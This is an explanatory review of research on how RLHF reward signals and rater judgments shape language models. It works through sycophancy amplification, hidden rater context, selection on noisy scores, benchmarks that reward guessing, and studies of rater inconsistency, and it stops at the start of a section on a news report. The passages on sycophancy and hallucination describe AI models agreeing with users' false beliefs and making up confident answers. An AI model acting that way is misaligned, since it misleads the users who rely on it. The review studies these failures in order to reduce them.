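The effect of this gap on the model follows from the exact solution of the training objective, π*, which reweights each answer's probability by e^(r/β). Rafailov and colleagues prove that π* is optimal by rewriting the objective for a model π as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. This divergence is smallest when π and π* are identical.

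For the two kinds of reply, the reweighting gives

odds of flattery after training = odds before × e^(0.20/β)

If the starting model flatters 30% of the time, its odds of flattering are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. With β at 0.1, training multiplies those odds by about 7.4, to 3.2, so the model flatters 76% of the time. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 55 and the rate is 96%. The next table gives the results for other levels of preference, from the same starting rate.

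| β | 45% of choices favour flattery | 50% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 30% | 76% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 30% | 96% |

A shift of ten percentage points in raters' choices can therefore move a strongly optimised model from almost never flattering to almost always flattering. Random error weakens this effect. If 20% of the labels also flip at random, the gap falls to 0.12 and the model with β at 0.1 flatters 59% of the time instead of 76%.

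These figures assume that raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward model has learned those choices perfectly from unlimited data, and that training reaches the exact optimum. They also assume that all flattering replies get one score and all accurate replies another. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the percentages illustrate a mechanism and do not predict how any product will behave.

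Since only the gaps between scores matter, a systematic error does harm only if it favours some answers over others.

Careless raters who click at random add random error, but those who skim make systematic errors because they notice tone and length and miss factual mistakes. If 80% of careful raters but only 40% of skimmers choose an accurate but curt reply over a warm one with a mistake in it, the warm reply wins a majority once skimmers make more than three quarters of the judgments. The flip-rate formula would not have predicted this, because skimmers' errors depend on what a hurried reader can see.

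### When training amplifies sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) drop the assumption that all flattering replies score the same. They study one form of sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a false belief the user has revealed. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says he thinks so but isn't sure.

Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for any prompt,

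change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

where the covariance and the average both run over the starting model's answers. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when agreeing replies tend to have a higher weight e^(r/β) than correcting ones.

The proof starts from the fact that the optimum reweights the starting model's answers by e^(r/β), so the new rate of agreement is E[A · e^(r/β)] / E[e^(r/β)]. Subtracting the old rate, E[A], over a common denominator gives the numerator E[A · e^(r/β)] − E[A] · E[e^(r/β)], which is the covariance of A and e^(r/β). In the earlier example with β at 0.1, the covariance is 1.35 and the average weight is 2.93. Dividing them gives a change of 0.46, which takes flattery from 30% to 76%.

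The covariance also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the user and how often it corrects them. Shapira and colleagues point out that if the model almost always corrects the user, whatever the user believes, there is little agreement to amplify, and they consider the effect practically eliminated. That holds only when optimization is weak. With the same 0.20 reward gap, a model that starts out flattering users 1% of the time reaches 7% at a β of 0.1 and 36% at a β of 0.05, where optimization is stronger.

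When β is large and training changes the model only slightly, the condition is simpler: sycophancy rises if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this reward gap to the raters. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting reply, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average the results. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the reward gap. If the choices fit only approximately, the average still predicts which kind of reply has the higher average reward, as long as it is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

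Knowing that raters usually prefer agreement isn't enough to predict how training will change sycophancy. If nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. Yet its average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections, because the fawning replies score so badly. Very light training would therefore reduce sycophancy slightly. At a β of 0.1, though, the model would drop the fawning replies and settle on the moderately agreeable ones, and the rate of agreement would rise from 30% to 96%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reverse can also happen, when a few corrections score extremely well. A developer who checks only average rewards can therefore be wrong about whether sycophancy will rise or fall.

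One experiment tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from factual benchmarks with a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a correct answer added. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies, and public reward models trained on human comparisons scored them. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the reward models generally favoured the correction on the rest. The language model had different instructions for each set of replies, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging or confident style rather than for agreement itself.

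They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour using best-of-N, in which the developer draws N replies from a model and delivers the one with the highest reward. Where reward favoured agreement, sycophancy rose as N increased, and where it favoured correction, sycophancy fell. The size of the gap may not matter under best-of-N. If every flattering reply scores even slightly more than every accurate one, the developer will deliver flattery whenever at least one of the N replies contains it. For a model that flatters 30% of the time, that happens 76% of the time when N = 4 and 96% when N = 9.

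Shapira and colleagues' proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the notation used here, the penalty is

λ = β · ln(average of e^(r/β) over agreeing replies / average of e^(r/β) over correcting replies)

or zero if that is negative. In the two-score example it comes to 0.20, which cancels the raters' lean and returns flattery to 30%. Of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is the closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The correction does not reduce the sycophancy that was there before.

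This correction is harder to apply than to derive. The developer needs to know during training which prompts contain a false belief, because penalizing agreement with true beliefs would teach the model to contradict users who are right. The developer also needs to detect agreement automatically, which can be difficult when a reply supports a belief only through which facts it includes. Training against an imperfect detector rewards the model for exploiting the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test their exact correction, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty lowered sycophancy.

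They suggest that raters may favour agreement because a supportive reply seems kinder, or because the rater shares the user's misconception. They conjecture that if the second explanation matters, sycophancy should be worse when the person who writes the prompt also rates the replies.

### Raters with different standards

The cases so far assume that raters share a standard and depart from it, either at random or in one direction. But a majority vote can also hide two groups of raters who each judge correctly by their own standard. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions.

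A reward model fitted in the usual way provably ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so scores and actual win rates must put the answers in the same order. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model free to give each answer any score.

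This order is sometimes what a developer would want. If hidden context only adds random variation of the same kind to every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to raters. A uniform flip rate also preserves the order, because it pulls every win rate towards one half by the same proportion.

Comparisons can favour the worse reply when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the chatbot's users lose one point of value when it mentions the grants, and 20% gain ten. Mentioning them is better on average, by 1.2 points. But a comparison records only which reply someone preferred, not how strongly, so replies that mention the grants lose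 80% of the time. At a β of 0.1, a model that mentioned them half the time before training would mention them in about one reply in a million afterward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any deterministic method using only comparisons between answers will, in some cases, rank the answers differently than their average value would, even with unlimited data. But they don't treat average value as a perfect goal, and they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

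The majority's favorite can also lose under the Borda count. Suppose 55% of raters like a short reply best, then a medium one, then a long one, while 45% prefer medium, then long, then short. The short reply wins 55% of its comparisons against each rival. The medium reply wins 45% against the short one and all of its comparisons with the long one, for an average of 72.5%, so it gets the highest reward. This may be a sensible compromise, but the short reply would win if the long one weren't in the pool.

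Raters could take advantage of this. If the 55% falsely claimed to prefer the long reply to the medium one, the medium reply's average would fall to 45% and their favourite would come first. A developer who uses raters as representatives, in Coyne's authority role, is therefore already using a voting rule through RLHF. Perhaps nobody chose that rule, and it can reward insincere votes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a real case of mixed standards, the preference data that Anthropic published in 2022. Raters had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both halves gets no label showing which standard was used. The team tested how often reward models scored a harmful reply above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. A model trained only on the helpfulness data did so 52% of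 the time, one trained only on the harmlessness data 4%, and one trained on both 25%. A developer could not just use the harmlessness model, because it was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful of two harmless replies.

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that raters applied different standards. The developer can then train on a score near the bottom of the range, so that an answer must be acceptable under nearly every standard to score well. In one version, using the low score reduced how often the reward model preferred harmful replies from 32% to 13%, without changing its accuracy on helpfulness. The test covered only choices between ready-made replies, and the team did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

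### Choosing the winner on a noisy score

Random error causes a different problem in evaluation, where developers compare many versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and each score includes an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will, on average, be about 1.5 points too high. With two candidates the overstatement is about 0.6 points, and with a hundred it is about 2.5.

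No individual score is biased, but choosing the highest one favours candidates whose errors happened to raise their scores. If the candidates' true quality varies as much as the error does, the winner of ten will score about 2.2 points above average and be about 1.1 points better, so selection helps, but half of the apparent lead is luck. Averaging four independent scores per candidate halves the error, and testing the winner again on fresh tasks gives an unbiased estimate of its quality.

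The same effect can undermine a safety limit. Suppose ten versions all have a true risk one point above what the developer allows. Each version has a 16% chance of passing the test by luck. If the developer tests all ten and releases any that passes, there is an 82% chance that at least one gets through.

Retesting does not remove systematic error. If the raters or the AI judge favour flattery, the version that flatters most gains an advantage and keeps it on new tasks scored by the same judges. Averaging more of their scores makes the wrong version more certain to win.

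### When right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A suite can also push a model in the wrong direction when every grade is correct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens with hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models produce. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

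Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, where some errors are unavoidable for a model that closely matches the statistics of its training text. For example, if 20% of birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect such a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The rest is about why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is.

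Suppose two models take the same 100-question test, and both answer 60 questions correctly. On the other 40, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets ten right. The second model scores 70 to the first model's 60, but it also gives users 30 wrong answers. A developer who uses the score to pick a model, or to reward one in training, will favour the model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers this way. The exception, WildBench, uses an AI judge with a ten-point rubric, but they note that the judge may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the point to reward models, which push a model towards detailed fabrications during training if they favour confidence and length over accuracy.

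The proposed remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. "I don't know" still earns zero. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of one point, 0.75 means three, and 0.9 means nine. (The paper lists a penalty of two for 0.75, which doesn't match its formula.) With t at 0.75, the guesser in the example would score 70 − 90 = −20, and the model that abstained would still score 60.

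Some school exams have long used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the established benchmarks, because a separate test for hallucinations has little effect if all the well-known rankings still reward guessing. They want the instructions to state the threshold, because the best level of caution depends on the penalty, and a model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't given.

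The calculation proves that the incentive exists but doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination it causes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF and related methods have reduced some kinds of falsehood. The scheme treats all errors alike, although a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong birthday. Somebody also still has to decide how cautious a model should be.

### What the models leave out

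The derivations about training assume ideal conditions. Both Shapira and colleagues and Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse reward models with unlimited data and complete freedom to fit it. Real reward models learn from limited data and make errors of their own, especially on answers unlike any that raters saw. The formulas above don't include those errors, so the formulas don't describe overoptimization.

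The theory's largest gap is generalization, meaning what a trained model does with prompts that were not in its training data. The equations treat every prompt separately. If raters favour flattery on questions about diet, the optimal policy flatters on those questions and is unchanged on all others. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it may learn a general habit of agreeing with users or something narrower about diet, and the equations don't predict which.

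Generalization matters for random error too. In the example, 68% of labels favour the better reply, so a majority vote would usually pick the right winner if many raters judged each pair. With only one rating per pair, 32% of the pairs have the wrong winner on record. The reward model can correct these errors only by learning from similar pairs, and it may memorise the errors instead. Whether random errors cancel out therefore depends on which pairs the network treats as similar, which nobody specifies when collecting the ratings.

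## Measurements of raters: consistency and disagreement

The training formulas assume some level of rater error, whether as a share of flipped labels or as a bias towards flattery. Researchers have to test the raters to find out how large these errors are in practice. They can show one person the same item twice, show several people the same item, or compare people's verdicts with a slower, more careful check. A rater can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

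### The same rater, twice

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finding about opinion surveys. In 1964, Converse reported that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers on several issues were close to random. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other people form a view on the spot, so their answer depends on the wording. For example, people make different choices when the same treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

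Researchers cannot detect this problem in most preference datasets, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets where they could test for it. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. To find similar prompts, the team used a language model to turn each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They kept pairs that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms.

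A pair counted as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms, so Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency extends well beyond a few bad raters.

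These figures probably overstate rater inconsistency. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical replies. In nearly all the others, the rater scored two different replies to the same prompt, and liking one more than the other is not inconsistent. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. It was 54.9% in a robustness check covering 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold.

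The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers considered three pairs equivalent and judged one prompt more harmful in each of the other four. In one of those four, the first prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the second asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. A rater who scored the second prompt 20 points higher gave the expected answer, but the 15-point rule counts the pair as inconsistent. By the researchers' classification, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were of this kind.

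A stricter count in the same paper gives 78 inconsistent pairs out of 673, or 11.6%. In 47 of them, the scores for equivalent prompts were more than 30 points apart. In the other 31, the rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the raters as a group scored these two differently, with averages of 80 and 65. The wording may have swayed people without their noticing, or they may have seen a real difference that the researcher missed.

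### Sorting the inconsistencies

The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 cases from PRISM in which one person gave different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores were 15 to 90 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four categories, which run from no preference at all to a real one:

| Category | What the researchers think happened | Cases | Example |
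|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference to report | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot, depending on what stood out | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the reply or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question received 47 and 1 |
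| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater had a real view that was still forming | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person received 63 and 85 |

The 57% figure applies only to these 44 cases, which the researchers picked because the scores differed. They acknowledge that the cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also categorised the cases by the content of each exchange rather than by anything the raters said. They put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk in the first category because they could think of no reason to prefer one score over another.

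Scores may also be less stable than the comparisons RLHF usually relies on. Someone who marks generously in the morning and harshly in the afternoon will give the same reply different scores, but may still choose the same winner from any pair. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete outputs can be more direct than giving an opinion on something abstract. They think problems arise mainly with contested qualities such as harmfulness and political neutrality.

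### Dropping the inconsistent raters

To find out whether inconsistency affects safety labels, the team sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, and each theme in which that rater had scored at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many scores drawn at random from all of that rater's scores

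A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores for prompts on one topic, such as privacy, vary as much as their scores for unrelated prompts. Most raters averaged below 1, and they did not fall into separate good and bad groups. The more consistent half gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average than the other half's.

The team then simulated panels of five raters, treating a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. The filter was crude because it removed every rater above the median for inconsistency. The appendix gives different counts, with 17 prompts flipping when panels came only from the consistent half and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. It does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

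The filtered labels may not be better. If one rater gives five prompts about weapons scores from 10 to 90, depending on how dangerous each one is, and another gives all five a 90, the first rater has the higher variance within the theme. The filter may therefore remove people for drawing careful distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model or a chatbot on the filtered labels, and they say that whether filtering would improve a reward model is an open question.

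### Is it just inattention?

A simpler explanation is that the raters were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content. This only partly answers the objection, because passing an attention check shows that a person was reading when the check appeared, not throughout the task, and a jump from 10 to 100 on a greeting is what one would expect from someone who is barely reading.

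They also argue that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient, so their errors cannot be noise around a shared average. But on a scale with fixed ends, noise can push ratings in one direction. A rater who picks numbers at random will average about 50. If most of the prompts deserve about 75, that rater will look lenient and also have an inconsistency ratio near 1. Careless rating could therefore explain at least some of the 13-point gap.

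Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the view that existing methods can handle the problem, for example by adding a parameter for each rater's reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. They reply that a single measure of noise does not distinguish between faults that need different remedies. A developer should discard an answer with no preference behind it, but reword a question whose answers depend on the phrasing.

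Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of the errors are systematic and so would not average out. They also argue that safety training still depends on human judgment, even if human preferences matter less elsewhere as developers turn to checkable rewards. They agree that only larger studies can show whether the errors are common enough to matter and whether they change trained models.

Repeating 5% of items in a job of 10,000 ratings would add an estimated $250 to a budget of $5,000. Each repeat would need to come at least 20 items after the original so that raters don't just remember their first answer.

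### Why raters disagree with each other

Giving a rater the same item more than once cannot reveal every problem. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean "informative", while another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Both can be perfectly consistent, and the difference appears only when they judge the same replies.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement in two datasets with several raters per item. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters favoured different replies in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one reply while others strongly preferred the other. The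 HelpSteer2 figures come from the full set of ratings, because the usual public release leaves out items with high disagreement.

They read samples of divided pairs and identified ten sources of disagreement. This table lists six of them, with the percentage of divided pairs in which each occurred. A pair can have more than one source.

| Source | What divides raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
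| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which poem or story is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | Whether someone notices a mistake, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

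The other four concern refusals. Raters disagreed about refusing for safety reasons, a model's claim that it could not do a task, whether a model should comply or refuse, and which of two refusals was better.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error. The table partly supports them, because mistakes in the replies played a part in at most a quarter of the divided pairs. However, the researchers inferred the reasons from the replies rather than asking the raters. A careless click on a pair with one long and one short reply would therefore look the same as a real disagreement about length.

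### What reward models learn from split votes

If raters split evenly between two replies, a reward model should give both similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on each dataset, using either the majority verdict or every individual vote. They trained one model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings to predict its five-point scores. On new pairs, the model's scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed, and still differed by 1.34 points where raters strongly disagreed.

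Including every vote made the reward models less confident overall, but no better at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on. The team measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is chance. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. A chatbot trained on such a model is rewarded about as strongly for a contested choice as for one that nearly everyone supports.

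Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, they propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply. They train theirs on the full distribution of votes, including ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. On MultiPref, this raised the AUROC for detecting contested pairs to 0.615, while accuracy at picking the preferred reply stayed at about 66%. This detection is better than chance, but a developer who relied on it would still miss many contested pairs.

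AI judges behaved much like the ordinary reward models. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided raters and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. When raters were split over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time, refusal 18% of the time, and a tie in the rest. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in the WildBench benchmark. On 21 of them, some models complied while others refused, and the benchmark's AI judge always preferred the reply that complied. A model designed to refuse whenever a substantial minority of people sees danger would therefore lose points on this benchmark.

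### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to judge 360 replies to invented messages about mental health. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written which. After practising with the rubric for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

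The intraclass correlation, which measures how reliable such scores are, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers commonly call values below 0.40 poor. The lowest was for boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits and advised professional help.

Averaging several raters makes a score more reliable. If a single rater's reliability is ρ, the average of k raters has a reliability of

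k · ρ / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

With the study's overall ρ of 0.269, the average rating of three psychiatrists has a reliability of 0.525. It would take about nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, which counts as excellent, and 32 to reach it for boundaries. But if psychiatrists hold different views of good care, a larger panel only gives a more precise average of those views. Jafari and colleagues point out that this average may not match any psychiatrist's actual judgment.

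The psychiatrists disagreed especially widely about replies on suicide and self-harm. Their scores differed from their shared average by 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm. The paper describes these as the categories with the widest disagreement, though in its table the figure for hallucinations is slightly higher than the one for suicidal thoughts (0.602 against 0.598). The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

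Interviews afterward helped explain the scores. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient if it could not. Psychiatrist B worried about replies so cold that the person would close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C stressed that a reply that suits one culture may be wrong for another. C also gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional, whereas A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without presenting itself as therapy. As a result, C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A rated 4.

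Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of principle that more training would not resolve, and argue that pushing experts to agree would only measure conformity. The interviews do show that C's low marks were deliberate, but the rubric may also have contributed to the disagreement. It defines a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 as a clear statement of the chatbot's role plus a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A reply that sensibly suggests seeing a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Separate questions about disclaimers and overstepping might have reduced the disagreement.

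Jafari and colleagues say that C saw the replies as more harmful than the other two psychiatrists did, because C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm. In their rubric, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently saw the least danger of the three. All three psychiatrists gave high average harm scores, between 3.9 and 4.8. When replies differ little in quality, the intraclass correlation can be low even if raters' scores are close, much as kappa can be low when one label dominates.

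Three raters are enough to show that qualified people can disagree persistently about the same replies, but too few to show how psychiatrists in general would divide or how common each approach is. All three had trained in the United States. Each scored every reply only once, so the study cannot separate firm opinions from day-to-day variation. Jafari and colleagues call their result an "existence proof" and ask for replication with other panels. The result also doesn't rule out high agreement under other conditions, such as when raters share training, as Bentley and colleagues' clinicians did.

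### Mistakes that raters share

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong if they all miss the same thing. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, then asked one group of online workers to score the results for quality and another to mark errors. To estimate the true error rate, the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 examples per error type themselves.

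The workers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive replies. The workers marked more factual errors in cautious replies than in replies written in the models' normal style, while the researchers marked fewer. The cautious replies tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, so they were not neutral judges, but the contrast is hard to explain if the workers were judging accuracy alone.

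Assertive replies also received higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This does not establish that assertiveness raised the scores, because better replies may also sound more confident. In an earlier experiment with 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer had the largest effect. Factual errors, which are harder to notice because a rater has to look up the facts, had a much smaller one.

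In that experiment, the team sometimes replaced a reply with one the same model had written for a different prompt. The workers rightly marked these replies as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of details. Asking raters separate questions, as Coyne recommends, may therefore not make their answers fully independent.

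The workers scored the mismatched reply lower in more than 97% of cases, which shows basic attention, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the missed errors. The models are old, and current ones make different mistakes, so the size of the effect may have changed. But newer models are more fluent, which gives raters fewer clues that something is wrong.

### Who the raters are

Findings on rater demographics are mixed. Jafari and colleagues cite DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, in which demographic factors predicted a substantial part of the disagreement between raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites work by Sap and colleagues showing that raters' identities and beliefs affect what they label as toxic. A developer who draws raters from a narrow group may therefore get labels that another group would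 dispute.

Other judgments seem to vary less. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked ten people per scenario to choose the better of two actions, and collected about 23,000 answers. People in different demographic groups were about equally likely to choose actions that expressed the traits under study. But this result compares averages, so two groups could still disagree about particular scenarios if their differences cancel out.

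Demographics may also affect what people prefer without affecting how consistent they are. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict raters' inconsistency from age, sex, race, education, income, politics and several psychological measures. Among the 97 raters in PluriHarms, none of these had more than a small effect. The theme of the prompt accounted for over four times as much variance as the rater did. A developer who wants consistent ratings would learn more from checking which topics get inconsistent ratings than from screening applicants by background.

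Expertise helps most when the question has a factual answer. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, people who took the time to check found errors that others had missed. The psychiatrists were also experts, but they disagreed partly about what a chatbot ought to do, which clinical training does not settle. Jafari and colleagues cite work by Gordon and colleagues that also found that experts often fail to resolve disagreements among ordinary raters and add new ones based on their professional perspective.

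### A hypothesis about raters' state

A rater's judgment may also change over a working day. Ghafouri and colleagues mention that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but they do not measure its effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that sustained stress or distressing material could change which replies raters prefer, and they describe how they would test this.

In their model, the Bradley-Terry formula still holds, but the score a rater would give a reply depends on the rater's state, such as rested or strained. The reward model learns from the average of the resulting probabilities over the states in which people worked. Mood effects act like random error if they are unrelated to one another and centred on a stable preference. But if many people are strained for long periods and strain pushes their choices the same way, the average shifts.

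Even a modest shift in raters' judgments could matter, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose rested raters choose a very comforting reply over a more measured one 50% of the time, and strained raters do so 60% of the time. If strained raters make 30% of the judgments, the comforting reply wins 53% of the time overall. With β at 0.1, training on these judgments would move a model from giving the comforting reply 50% of the time to 77%.

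Shared working conditions could also correlate raters' errors, so each additional label adds less information. If the correlation between any two labels is ρ, then n labels carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, a thousand labels are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. An agreement statistic would not detect an effect that raters share.

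Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways raters' psychological strain might affect preference data. People may move between labelling harmful content and comparing replies, carrying the effects of one job into the other, or the comparison work itself may expose them to distressing material. Most public evidence of such strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, and they acknowledge that there is less direct evidence about preference ranking.

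The paper makes five testable predictions, with minimum effect sizes for a first audit, and outlines a pilot study on publicly available models. The audit would use features of word choice, conversation structure and safety to look for a pattern the paper calls "survival level emotional authenticity". The paper does not yet show that these features can be measured reliably or that they capture the intended pattern.

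Even if the audit finds the pattern, the cause will be uncertain. A model may comfort users strongly because calm, well-rested raters like that style, or because the developer asked for it. A more direct test would be to show the same raters the same pairs of replies at the start and end of their shifts, on both ordinary and distressing assignments. That requires records of who rated what, when, and what they had seen beforehand. Preference datasets often lack rater identities and usually omit workload, breaks and earlier exposure to harmful material.

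## What raters report about their work

Most public information about raters' working conditions comes from leaked instructions and from raters who speak to reporters or answer surveys. These accounts can show that a practice exists but not how common it is, because the people who speak up are not a random sample of raters. They also don't show how a practice affects a finished model, because nobody has traced these raters' judgments into one.

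### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes how OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. Cox drew on internal documents, real prompts and an interview with someone who works on the project.

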